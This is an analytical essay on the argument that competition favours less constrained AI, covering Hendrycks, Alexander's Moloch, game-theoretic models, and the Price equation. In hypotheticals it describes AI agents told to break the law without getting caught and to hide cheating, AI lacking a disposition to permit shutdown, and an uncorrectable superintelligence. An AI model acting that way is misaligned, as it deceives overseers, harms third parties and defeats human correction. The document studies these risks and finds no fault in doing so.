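# Moloch, natural selection and the claim that competition favours less constrained AI

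## The claim that competition favours the less constrained

The selection argument is the claim that competition will leave the less constrained firms, states or AI systems in the lead. A constraint here is any rule, value or safeguard that stops an actor from doing something that might help it compete. The argument matters to the debate on AI risk because, if it is sound, AI could turn out badly even though most developers mean well, since competition would push aside the careful ones. The blogger Scott Alexander made a general argument of this kind about societies in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, used evolutionary theory to make one about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

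Hendrycks illustrates the idea with a hypothetical story. Corporations hand more and more of their work to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, and each corporation attaches side-constraints to the goal. A careful corporation writes "don't break the law", while a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents might behave alike on most days, but when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice, the second does better because it has an option that the first lacks. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker side-constraints will "generally outperform" the others. The corporations in his story use the agents themselves, but the story extends easily to companies that sell them. If buyers look at results and cannot see how an agent got them, the company with the laxer instruction wins customers, and the more scrupulous company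 has to relax its own instruction or shrink.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The reasoning behind the story has four premises:

1. Several actors compete for something they need.
2. Dropping a constraint improves an actor's chances.
3. The competitors, or whoever chooses among them, keep and copy what succeeds.
4. Nothing outside the competition changes what succeeds.

Conclusion: the less constrained actors come to lead, and the constraint becomes rare.

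If all four hold for long enough, the conclusion follows. They are very different sorts of claim, however, and call for different evidence.

Whether actors compete at all depends on markets and relations between states, such as how many developers can build a leading system, how easily customers can switch, and whether one country is so far ahead that it can be careful without being overtaken. Hendrycks himself describes a world without this competition, in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another. The intentions of its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI. He thinks this is highly improbable because he expects many systems to improve side by side.

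Most of the weight rests on the premise that dropping a constraint pays, and Hendrycks's story supports it by logic more than by observation. Suppose the constrained agent can choose any action in a set *A*, and the unconstrained agent can choose any action in *A* or in a further set *B*. If both choose well, the second cannot do worse:

max *u*(*a*) over *A* ∪ *B* ≥ max *u*(*a*) over *A*,

where *u*(*a*) is what action *a* earns. This is correct as long as each action earns the same whichever set the agent has. It can fail once other people respond to the constraint itself. A client may open his books only to an agent that will not lie, and an insurer may charge less to cover an agent that will not break the law, so the constrained agent may receive offers that its rival never sees. What one needs, then, is comparative evidence: how more and less constrained competitors fared in the same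 market, what trust was worth there and how often cheating came to light. In a magazine article, Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, states the premise more narrowly. Most businesses follow the law, he writes, but where stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is very lucrative and hard to detect, a business that does so will most likely outperform its principled competitors. How common such situations are is an empirical question, and the story cannot answer it.

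The evidence on whether success is copied comes from history, from whether a practice that worked passed to the next product, management or model. This is probably the easiest premise to grant for AI systems, because developers can duplicate software exactly and usually build new systems from the methods and data of old ones. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject much of Hendrycks's case in *The Selfish Machine?*, but a short version of their critique, *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems form lines of descent, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and that the market weeds out the unsuccessful ones. The selection argument needs something more specific, because a rival who imitates a successful agent may copy its accuracy or low price but not its attitude to the law.

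The last premise concerns laws, treaties, liability and professional norms. The evidence on it comes from cases that show whether these institutions changed who won, and how well they held up when breaking them became more profitable.

### What counts as winning

These arguments involve three kinds of competitor, which differ in what counts as success and in the constraints they might drop. A firm succeeds by making profits and gaining market share, and it might give up safety testing that delays a product. A state succeeds by surviving and gaining power relative to other states, and it might give up a limit on autonomous weapons. An AI system succeeds when people or other programs copy and deploy it, so Hendrycks defines its fitness as its degree of propagation. The constraint it lacks might be a disposition to let its operators switch it off.

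Hendrycks moves fairly freely between AI systems, companies and states. In the magazine article, Hendrycks says that the dynamics which push companies to hand over control "will apply not just to companies but also to nations". Perhaps they will, but success for one of the three does not guarantee success for another. A free model can spread to millions of computers while its developer loses money. A government may keep an unprofitable AI company alive because it wants the company's systems for its army. We also can't learn much about states from company bankruptcies, since states seldom disappear and a state that falls behind usually has time to change course.

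If customers and developers decide which AI systems to copy, the systems that suit them will spread. Boudry and Friederich point out that people may well select for docility and obedience, as breeders of domestic animals have done. A constraint can therefore be the reason an AI system succeeds, and a firm under heavy competitive pressure may compete by offering that constraint. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

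### The prisoner's dilemma

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where a formal model would have been more useful, and that he could have adapted one of the many models in evolutionary biology and economics. The prisoner's dilemma is about the simplest model that would work. It is named after a story in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, although both do better if both stay silent than if both testify. Here the players are two firms, each of which can keep or drop a constraint. In each cell of the table, the first number is Firm A's profit and the second is Firm B's.

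| | Firm B keeps the constraint | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the constraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A drops it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the constraint, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. A does better by dropping the constraint in both cases, and so does B, so both drop it and earn 1 each instead of 3. With more than two players this becomes a multipolar trap, in which each actor gains by giving up something they all value, and they all lose it as a result. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, described the two-person game on the podcast Clearer Thinking as the simplest form of Moloch, Alexander's name for the impersonal force that such traps seem to exert. She specified that the players meet only once.

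So far the table has described firms that choose, but the selection argument also covers firms that never reconsider their behaviour. If firms in a large market meet in random pairs and a share *p* of them lack the constraint, an unconstrained firm earns 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* on average, while a constrained firm earns 3(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 3 − 3*p*. The unconstrained firm earns 1 more whatever *p* is. If firms with higher earnings grow faster, or if others imitate them, *p* rises towards 1. Average earnings across the market are 3 − 2*p*, so they fall from 3 when every firm has the constraint towards 1 when none does, even though unconstrained firms earn more than constrained ones at every stage.

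If a regulator fines firms for dropping the constraint, the expected fine, *f*, is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A firm that drops the constraint then earns 4 − *f* or 1 − *f*, against 3 or 0 for a firm that keeps it. When *f* is greater than 1, keeping the constraint is better whatever the rival does. The firms compete as hard as before, but the process that spread lawbreaking through the market now starts to remove it. One version of the lax instruction in Hendrycks's story is based on this calculation, since it allows the agent to risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits".

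Firms that expect to meet again may keep a constraint without a regulator. Suppose each keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first round, because it earns 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, because it earns 1 instead of 3. If *δ* is the chance that another round follows, cheating brings no net gain when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3, so the firms need only a one-in-three chance of another round. But each firm must notice when the other cheats, and an agent ordered not to get caught will try to hide the cheating.

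The table's numbers may also be wrong. If a firm that cuts corners alone would earn 2 instead of 4, say because its customers leave after an accident, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then does best to keep the constraint if it expects its rival to keep it, and to drop it otherwise, so credible assurances could be enough for both to keep it. Much of the disagreement about AI competition is about which of these games the developers are playing.

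### A strong and a conditional reading

The selection argument has two readings. On the strong reading, competition will remove constraints whatever institutions exist. On the conditional reading, it will remove them unless rules or agreements change what succeeds. In the model with the regulator, the conditional reading means that constraints disappear when *f* is below 1. The strong reading also requires that nobody can keep *f* above 1 for long.

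The claim that regulation must fail needs its own argument, and the usual one is that governments compete too. A country that fines its AI companies may lose ground to one that does not. Hendrycks makes a version of this point when he writes that competition within and between nations "pushes against any common-sense safety measures". This is a serious consideration, but pressure against regulation does not prove that regulation must fail.

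Hendrycks's wording wavers between the two readings, but his work as a whole fits the conditional reading better than the strong one. In the magazine article, he writes that companies that resist handing power to AI "don't stand a chance", but he also asks governments for regulation and for money for safety research, which would be pointless if the outcome were settled. He makes his starkest claim in a set of lecture slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), where he writes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection". Misalignment here is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Even this claim is conditional on natural selection, and in the 2023 paper Hendrycks writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent competitive struggles and "thwart natural selection".

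Others have come closer to claiming that the outcome is inevitable. In "The future of AI is already written", the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued that physical limits and economic incentives fix the course of technology whatever people choose. Their argument has the same form, though it concerns which technologies arrive rather than which constraints survive. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, took their message to be that those who cannot beat automation might as well join it, and replied that societies can steer which technologies they develop first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objected that such determinism leaves out agency altogether, and argued that humanity, though poorly coordinated now, could become better at acting together.

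Critics speak of naturalisation because the strong reading treats arrangements that people made and could change, such as a market where lawbreaking is profitable, as facts of nature. Pasquinelli (2026) makes a related complaint in *Vectors for Workers*, placing the rise of AI in a long struggle between capital and labour and refusing to treat it as "a neutral technological advance".

The two readings also differ in what could refute them. If an institution faced real competition and still kept, for generations, a constraint that put it at a disadvantage, that would count heavily against the strong reading, but it is what we would expect if the conditional reading were true. A defender of the strong reading can always reply that the institution has not fallen yet, but unless they set a limit on how long that should take, no evidence could count against their claim.

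### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea that machines evolve, and may displace their makers, is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the future novelist Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand and obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 he published a letter in The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. Butler compared clocks and watches to species, and suggested that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that machines would come to rule the earth and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat people well because they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human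 servitude had already begun.

Butler had already written that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, which is close to what the critics Boudry and Friederich say about domestication. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that people would keep improving machines because each improvement served them, and would lose their supremacy by doing so.

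Butler's letter does not describe rivals who gain by dropping a constraint. Alexander's essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014, centres on such rivals, and machines that replace workers are one of its many examples. The name Moloch comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg* interprets the poem's Moloch as American capitalism, whereas Alexander regards capitalism as only part of what the name covers. In 2023 Hendrycks combined Butler's evolving machines with Alexander's ruinous competition, and linked both to the conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection.

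## "Meditations on Moloch" and the idea of a multipolar trap

In the second part of "Howl", Ginsberg asks what monster of cement and aluminium has eaten people's minds, and answers that it was Moloch. Alexander takes up the question and asks more plainly, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He doesn't blame a literal demon, but he finds the name useful because picturing civilisation as a single being with a will makes it obvious how little it resembles one. He argues that nobody needs to want the prisons and smokestacks of the poem, because each person who keeps them going is responding sensibly to what everybody else does.

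Alexander calls capitalism "a piece" of Moloch, "even a big piece", but he does not equate the two because some of Ginsberg's lines, such as the one about a cloud of sexless hydrogen, make little sense as descriptions of an economic system. A better reason is that his examples include rats on an island, tumours and military budgets, none of which depends on a market.

### The fish farms

The example Alexander relies on most is older than the essay. It comes from an FAQ criticising libertarianism, which he wrote in 2010 and revised in 2013, according to the blogger Artir's reply, *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*. Alexander later reposted the FAQ as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

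A thousand companies each run one fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

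| Farms without a filter | Each farm without one earns | Each farm with one earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

In the story, a farmer called Steve is the first to disconnect his filter. His neighbours see him earning $300 a month more than they do, and they copy him. By the time 400 farms have disconnected, Steve earns less than he did when everyone filtered, but reconnecting would reduce his income further. Whatever the others do, a farm that disconnects saves $300 a month and loses $1 to its own waste, so it gains $299. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together are $700 a month worse off. Steve persuades his neighbours to sign a voluntary pact to use filters, but one of them, Mike, stays out and earns $999, and the rest gradually disconnect too.

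Alexander's FAQ doesn't explain why all thousand farms would voluntarily install filters in the first place. The first farm to do so would have paid $300 to save itself $1, so farmers as selfish as the ones who later disconnect would never have reached the point of earning $700 each. If the farmers were able to cooperate well enough to install the filters, they presumably have some way to keep everyone using them.

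Suppose somebody fines any farm without a working filter. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the expected fine has to exceed the gain from defecting, which here is $299 a month. If an inspector visits only one farm in ten each month, the fine has to be more than $2,990. Every farm then keeps filtering and earns $700 a month, less its share of the inspector's wages. In Alexander's version, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens force against anyone who doesn't filter.

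A change of ownership can have the same effect, but only if it leaves few enough owners. Alexander chose fish farming because waste drifts across boundaries, so dividing the lake into private parcels doesn't help. But a company that owns *m* of the farms saves itself *m* dollars with every filter it runs, so it will filter at all of them once *m* is more than 300. Three companies with about 333 farms each would keep the lake clean without a law or a pact. The fine changes what succeeds, which is the fourth premise of the selection argument, whereas the mergers change the number of competitors, which is the first. Artir, in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, gives the 2000 merger of PayPal and X.com as a real case of rivals joining up instead of exhausting each other, though he allows that the story may be idealised. A merger can also harm people outside it, since a single owner of every farm on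 the lake could charge what it liked for fish.

Artir would rather have the farmers go to court and sign a contract that binds them only if all thousand sign. Each farmer then compares $700 if he signs with nothing if he refuses, because the others won't filter without him. Once the contract is in force, the court fines anyone who breaks it. Artir sees that a stubborn farmer could demand a payment *P* from each of the others, which would give him $700 + 999*P* and leave them $700 − *P* each. Since the total is still $700,000, he treats this as a dispute about who had the right to pollute, which courts can settle.

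A flat refusal is harder to deal with. If Mike won't sign on any terms, the other 999 farmers would do better to filter without him and earn $699 each than to go back to earning nothing, and Mike knows it. A pact among *s* farms leaves each member with *s* − 300 dollars, so it is worth having even if nearly 700 farms stay out. The threat to call off the pact works only if the farmers would really carry it out. A court that could bind Mike against his will would solve the problem, but it would be doing what Steve did as king. Alexander says that government works through agreements and a way to enforce them, and that guilds, schools and friendships have both too. Artir prefers to call this governance, and reserves "government" for something large and unchallengeable. Much of their disagreement is about whether enforcement has to come from one sovereign body.

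### How selfish the farmers have to be

Artir complains more broadly that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness. He suggests that assuming 95 per cent selfishness instead would do most of what is needed for niceness to win. In the lake example, it wouldn't be enough by itself. A farmer who values other people's dollars at five cents each loses $299 by running his filter, and the others gain $999, which is worth about $50 to him. He would need to value their dollars at about 30 cents each to run the filter out of kindness.

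Supporting a rule takes much less goodwill. When the other farms are all filtering, a farmer who values a dollar to someone else at five cents would report a neighbour's disconnected filter as long as reporting cost him less than about $36, a figure that takes the neighbour's loss into account. So Artir may be right that a little concern for others can achieve a lot, provided the farmers have a rule for it to support.

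Competition can also remove the people who have goodwill. A farmer who filters out of kindness earns $300 less than one who doesn't, so if the lowest earners sell their farms, the kind farmers go first. Artir's point is therefore stronger against a story in which people choose than against one in which the market replaces them. Answering the second kind of story requires showing that decent people do better, which would challenge the premise that dropping a constraint brings an advantage. On the podcast Very Bad Wizards, the hosts hinted at this answer when they asked whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich and Robert Frank. Frank, an economist, has argued that honest people can prosper because others seek them out as partners.

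Alexander's FAQ cites the cod fishery off Atlantic Canada as evidence that voluntary pacts fail. Fishermen were warned that the stock would collapse, but anyone who caught less would only have left more for the others, and the stock did collapse. Alexander thinks strict quotas would have saved it, and blames their absence on resistance to regulation. This explanation slightly weakens his case for regulation, because it means the government gave way to the fishermen.

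The economist David Friedman made a similar point about government. Alexander had written in his Non-Libertarian FAQ that communities have no loophole-free protection against harm to third parties "besides government and things that are functionally identical to it". Friedman replied that the statement is still true without the quoted words, meaning that government doesn't provide such protection either. A blogger collected his reply in *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016). When Alexander reposted the FAQ a year later, he wrote that he now thought differently about some of its subjects, but didn't think he had come to see anything in it as outright false. Finding out how often people escape such dilemmas requires fieldwork like Elinor Ostrom's on shared resources, which *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* describes.

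### Fourteen examples and a common form

The fish farms are the third of fourteen examples in the essay. In the first ten, which include the prisoner's dilemma, competition is severe. A garment manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more can't, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the houses they would have had anyway. Farming peoples displace hunter-gatherers, even if the hunter-gatherers lived better. In the last four, something such as social stigma limits the competition, and the result is waste. For instance, a scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own gets fewer striking results than her colleagues, so the field keeps a method that its members know is poor.

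Alexander thinks all of these are multipolar traps because competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. This contains the first three premises of the selection argument. It includes the fourth as a condition, because he says that the outcome is impossible to avoid "given insufficient coordination". His essay therefore fits the conditional reading, although he is very pessimistic about whether people can coordinate well enough.

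The cases don't all fit the form. In his purest case, rats have filled an island to its limit, so some of every generation starve. One sect gives up making art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. This happens without any rat having to envy another or calculate anything, whereas Steve's neighbours look at his profits and decide to copy him.

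Before his list begins, Alexander describes an example at the other extreme, an imaginary country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rules. They all hate this, but none can safely stop. Nobody gains an edge by giving something up. Enforcement keeps the citizens trapped, although it also saves the fish farms, so a society can be highly coordinated and still be in a trap.

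Artir thinks the electric-shock country's system would collapse once people talked about it at dinner. Somebody would tell their family that the rules are absurd, the family would turn out to agree, and the idea would spread from one trusted group to another. This would take a lot of trust. If each listener has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, a dissenter who speaks to twenty people has only about a 36 per cent chance of not being betrayed.

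Artir's more useful criticism is that the name Moloch covers several different problems, including ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the defects of human biology, and that grouping them makes them look more formidable than they are. In a dollar auction, for example, the runner-up must pay as well as the winner, so people can end up bidding ten dollars for one. Artir says that explaining the rules beforehand is enough to prevent this. That solves a problem of ignorance, but it wouldn't help the fish farmers, who already understand their situation.

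Artir also objects to Alexander's description of cancer as a cell defecting from the body, since cells don't decide anything. He is right that "defecting" is the wrong word, but cancer is still one of the better examples of the selection argument. A line of cells that divides faster spreads through the body without any cell intending to, and Alexander notes that the immune system keeps this in check.

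The tenth example is the race to the bottom, in which governments cut taxes and regulations to attract business. Artir cites published research that found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in rules that protect employees. If he has read it correctly, the same pressure can weaken one constraint but not another, and one would have to examine each separately.

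### Why the race has not reached the bottom

Alexander asks why, if all this is right, people aren't already living like the rats. He gives four reasons, one of which is surplus. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat far better than they need to, until their numbers catch up with the food. He thinks humanity is in a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson has called the dream time, and can pursue art and philosophy for as long as the surplus lasts.

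Physical limits also restrain a multipolar trap. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so at some point cruelty becomes unprofitable. Alexander draws on the historian John Moes, who argued that the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient, and that ancient owners often did better by paying slaves or letting them buy their freedom. Artir replies that, according to the economic historian Robert Fogel, Southern slavery was efficient. If Fogel is right, slavery can be much crueller than Alexander supposed and still be profitable.

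The third restraint is that competitors often have to please people to win. Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation in desperate competition with its rivals. It can't let quality fall too far, because Americans would stop buying the coffee, or treat its workers too badly, because they would leave. He calls this arrangement fragile. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes customers ill without their knowing why, the plantation will use it. If a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, wages will fall, and if someone invents a coffee-picking robot, the workers' welfare will stop mattering to the business. Elections have the same weakness, because being electable is only roughly the same as governing well. A politician who thinks prison terms are too long may still be afraid to look soft on crime.

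Coordination is the fourth, and the only one that Alexander calls a good reason, since he expects the others to give way in time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, thinks this gets the emphasis backwards. He goes through all fourteen examples and finds that most of the things people value have survived. "Poisons don't keep making their way into the coffee", people in most Malthusian traps still have lives outside work, and local governments pass rules that business dislikes all the time. He attributes the pessimism to a habit of treating competition as perfect, at least in the long run. Perfect competition is the economist's model of a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and no barriers to entry. It drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that spends anything on its principles can't cover its costs.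 Real markets seldom meet these conditions, and a firm with loyal customers or an unusual product has some money to spend on its principles.

Mowshowitz's list is good evidence that the traps have not already closed, but it is less clear why. Growers may keep poison out of coffee because they are under less pressure than Alexander imagines, because buyers would find out, or because inspectors test for it. Only the first explanation concerns imperfect competition. Inspectors are an institution that changes what succeeds, so Alexander could cite them in support of his own view.

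Mowshowitz also makes a bolder claim, which goes against the second premise. When people give up everything they value, he writes, they do it so that others will notice, and almost never because it is more efficient. He says he hasn't yet justified this claim. He includes slack, the freedom to do something other than what the competition requires, among the things they give up.

Alexander's later essay "Studies on Slack" (2020) imagines a planet where an eye needs three parts. Each part makes an animal eat 1 per cent more, and none is any use without the other two. If competition is so fierce that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, the first animal with one part dies and eyes never evolve. If competition is looser, a few such animals survive long enough to have descendants with all three parts, and those descendants outcompete everything else. Fierce competition can therefore eliminate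 a trait before it becomes an advantage. This complicates the second premise, because an actor that drops a constraint may improve its chances this year but ruin them over twenty years.

His fable "The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015) is more hopeful still. One goddess commands living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival can't cancel the command, so she shows them that they will multiply better if cells join into bodies and people into societies. A fable isn't proof, but this one describes a way for cooperation to win the competition outright, which the 2014 essay largely leaves out.

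### What technology changes

Alexander is pessimistic mostly because he expects technology to weaken all four restraints. A trap requires an opportunity to trade something valuable for an advantage, and technology creates more of these opportunities. Drugs and tracking devices would let a slave owner push people past the old physical limits, and robots would remove the need for workers whose wishes count. Better propaganda would make it easier for politicians to please voters without governing well. The internet helps people to organise, but it also lets them trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop.

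Alexander's discussion of population growth shows how much can depend on the third premise, that what succeeds is kept and copied. Members of Quiverfull, a Christian movement, try to have as many children as possible. They calculate that if they started as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. This is correct if all the children stay. But Alexander found that they concede, in their own article, that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight children remain, which is too few to replace their parents, so the movement shrinks despite having four times as many children as its neighbours. A mind that runs on a computer could copy itself in moments, and it would not lose copies in this way because they would share its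 opinions. Alexander takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and concludes that such copying would use up any surplus.

Mowshowitz accepts that the ordinary defences won't be enough against artificial general intelligence or another very powerful optimising process, and is optimistic only about problems that don't involve one. Artir concedes less, because he sees no reason why rights couldn't restrain minds on computers as they restrain people now. He also points out that the essay uses everyday problems that somebody knows how to solve to support claims about speculative problems that nobody knows how to solve. This criticism seems fair, since examples such as polluted lakes tell us little about whether a society of copied minds could enforce an agreement.

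Technology can strengthen enforcement too. If a cheap sensor at every outflow replaced the inspector who visits one farm in ten, the fine needed to keep the lake clean would drop from $2,990 to $299. The traps will get worse on balance only if new ways of gaining from a sacrifice arrive faster than new ways of detecting and punishing it. Alexander describes vivid scenarios in which this happens, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

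### The Gardener

A trap comes from many parties pulling against each other, and its opposite is a garden, where one gardener decides what grows. Governments act as the gardener for fish farms, but politicians compete for office and states compete with each other, so governments fall into traps of their own. Alexander therefore takes an argument for monarchy seriously. A king has already won, he writes, and can set everyone else's incentives without having to obey any himself. Alexander doesn't endorse the conclusion, since the king may turn out to be someone like Stalin. The premise is also doubtful, because a king needs generals and officials to carry out his orders, and Artir adds that he has to reckon with other kings. On Artir's reading, the argument works only for a monarch of the whole world.

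Alexander makes much the same point when he discusses Gnon, a name that the philosopher Nick Land made by reversing the initials of "Nature and Nature's God" and changing a letter. Land argued that societies which defy Gnon decline, and that people should conform. Another blogger, Warg Franklin, proposed to "capture" Gnon by building a walled garden, a strictly ordered society that would keep capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under control. Alexander admires the proposal but says it would fail, because outsiders who accepted fewer limits would overtake the garden or force it to spend more and more on its wall. He replies to Land that Gnon is only Moloch under another name, and that obeying it brings no reward.

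The hosts of Very Bad Wizards wondered whether Alexander was a little too friendly to Land. Alexander rejects Land's advice but keeps much of his picture of the world, in which a force of nature gradually destroys whatever people value. That picture fits badly with Alexander's remark earlier in the essay that people can change incentives, just as they can level ground and dig canals.

Since local gardens fail, Alexander wants to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The Gardener would be a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Alexander follows Bostrom in supposing that a machine able to design better machines could improve so quickly that it left every rival behind and then prevented new ones from arising. The first premise would then no longer hold, because nobody would be left to compete. He calls the Gardener Elua, after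 a god of flowers and free love in a series of fantasy novels.

The plan needs one machine to get far ahead, and Alexander says that if several did so together, "we would be super-doomed". The winner must also have the right goals, because with no competitors left, nobody could correct a Gardener whose idea of human values was slightly wrong. The plan is meant to prevent endless competition among copied minds, but it risks producing a superintelligence with a senseless goal, and Alexander considers these the two most likely bad endings.

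Artir describes this as two hard problems, building a superintelligence and then making it nice. He proposes an alternative that he thinks is slightly easier. The people who use a lake, a river or perhaps the atmosphere would own it in common and make rules for its use, which courts would enforce, with some altruism to help. He doesn't claim that people will necessarily manage it. Much depends on how many failures the world could withstand. If one fishery collapses, people can learn from it and manage the next one better, but Alexander is worried about a technology that might allow only one mistake.

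## What natural selection requires and what it leaves open

Steve's neighbours and the rats on Alexander's island all lose something they valued. The rats lose art because the sects that keep making it die out, whereas the farmers change their minds about using filters. The filters can disappear without any farmer going out of business, and the same thousand people can still own the lake at the end.

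Actors in a trap change their behaviour by choice, whereas under natural selection the mix of behaviour changes because some variants die out while others multiply or are copied. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose two identical firms study the prisoner's dilemma table and both drop the constraint at the same time. This is a trap without selection, since the firms never differed and neither replaced the other.

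*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), gives an example of selection without a trap. Every individual splits into two copies of itself. Type A has a more efficient metabolism and splits every day, while type B needs two days. A therefore multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, or about 1.41, so A soon makes up nearly the whole population. This happens without anyone choosing anything and without A giving up anything that B still has.

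The difference between a trap and selection affects both what could be done and what evidence is needed. Competitors can fall into a trap in an afternoon, and a promise that both sides believe may be enough to get them out. Selection usually needs many rounds of growth and replacement, but promises do little to stop it, because the competitors who keep them shrink. To show that firms are in a trap, one has to know what each would gain by changing its behaviour. To show that selection is at work, one has to know whether the firms differ in lasting ways that affect their growth.

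### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin set out roughly these conditions, although his wording changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares two versions. In 1970 he required that individuals vary, that variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that fitness be heritable, so that parents who contribute more to future generations have offspring who do the same. In 1978 he required only that the variation be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.

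Godfrey-Smith prefers the later wording. If tall people have more children than short people and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Similarly, a market could lose a constraint in a few bad years and not regain it once keeping it is no longer costly.

The conditions don't guarantee change. In one exception, which Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, rich people have more children, and their children are richer than other people's, but children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. In a numerical version with twelve individuals, the two tendencies cancel exactly, so the distribution of wealth stays the same between generations. In another, individuals of medium height do best, and inheritance keeps producing tall and short ones. If customers avoided the most scrupulous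 AI agents and regulators shut down the most reckless, selection might likewise keep the average agent somewhere in between.

If a disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces, the mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith regards this culling as only a part of evolution by natural selection. He doesn't require variation to be random, and he doesn't exclude cases in which people do the selecting. A population can still meet his conditions when an engineer deliberately designs a new variant or a breeder picks the tamest animals, though Godfrey-Smith thinks selection may explain less of the result when the variation is already biased toward useful traits.

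### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to write down how much of a change comes from selection. For any trait that one can measure in a population,

*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*).

Member *i* of the population has trait value *zᵢ* and fitness *wᵢ*, the number of successors it leaves. *Z* is the average trait value, *W* is the average fitness, and Δ*Z* is the change in *Z* from one period to the next. Δ*zᵢ* is the change in the trait from member *i* to the average of its successors. E means the average over all members. Cov, the covariance, is the average of the product *wᵢzᵢ* minus the product of the averages, *WZ*, so it is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors.

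The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The second term covers everything else, including imperfect copying (Frank, 2012, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*).

We first have to decide what the members are. Suppose the lake has only ten farms, Steve alone has disconnected his filter, and three neighbours then do the same. Let *z* be 1 for a farm without a filter and 0 for a farm with one. The average of *z* rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If the members are farms, each has exactly one successor, itself a month later. All the farms therefore have the same fitness, so the covariance is zero and the whole change of 0.3 is in the second term.

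If the members are practices instead, and the neighbours really copied Steve, then his practice has four successors, the three filtering practices they gave up have none, and the other six have one each. The same change of 0.3 now falls entirely in the covariance term. Both calculations are correct, but the second requires that the neighbours copied Steve. If they had worked out the advantage for themselves, their decisions would have no connection to his, and it would be hard to call the change selection.

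### A worked example

Suppose 10 per cent of the AI agents in a market are unconstrained, meaning they will break the law when doing so is profitable. Customers order more of them, so their number grows by a factor of 1.05 per period, while the number of constrained agents stays constant (a factor of 1.00). Every copy behaves like the original, so the second term is zero.

Here *z* is 1 for an unconstrained agent and 0 for the rest, and average fitness is 1.005. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 1.005 = 0.0045. Dividing it by average fitness shows that the unconstrained share rises by about 0.45 percentage points.

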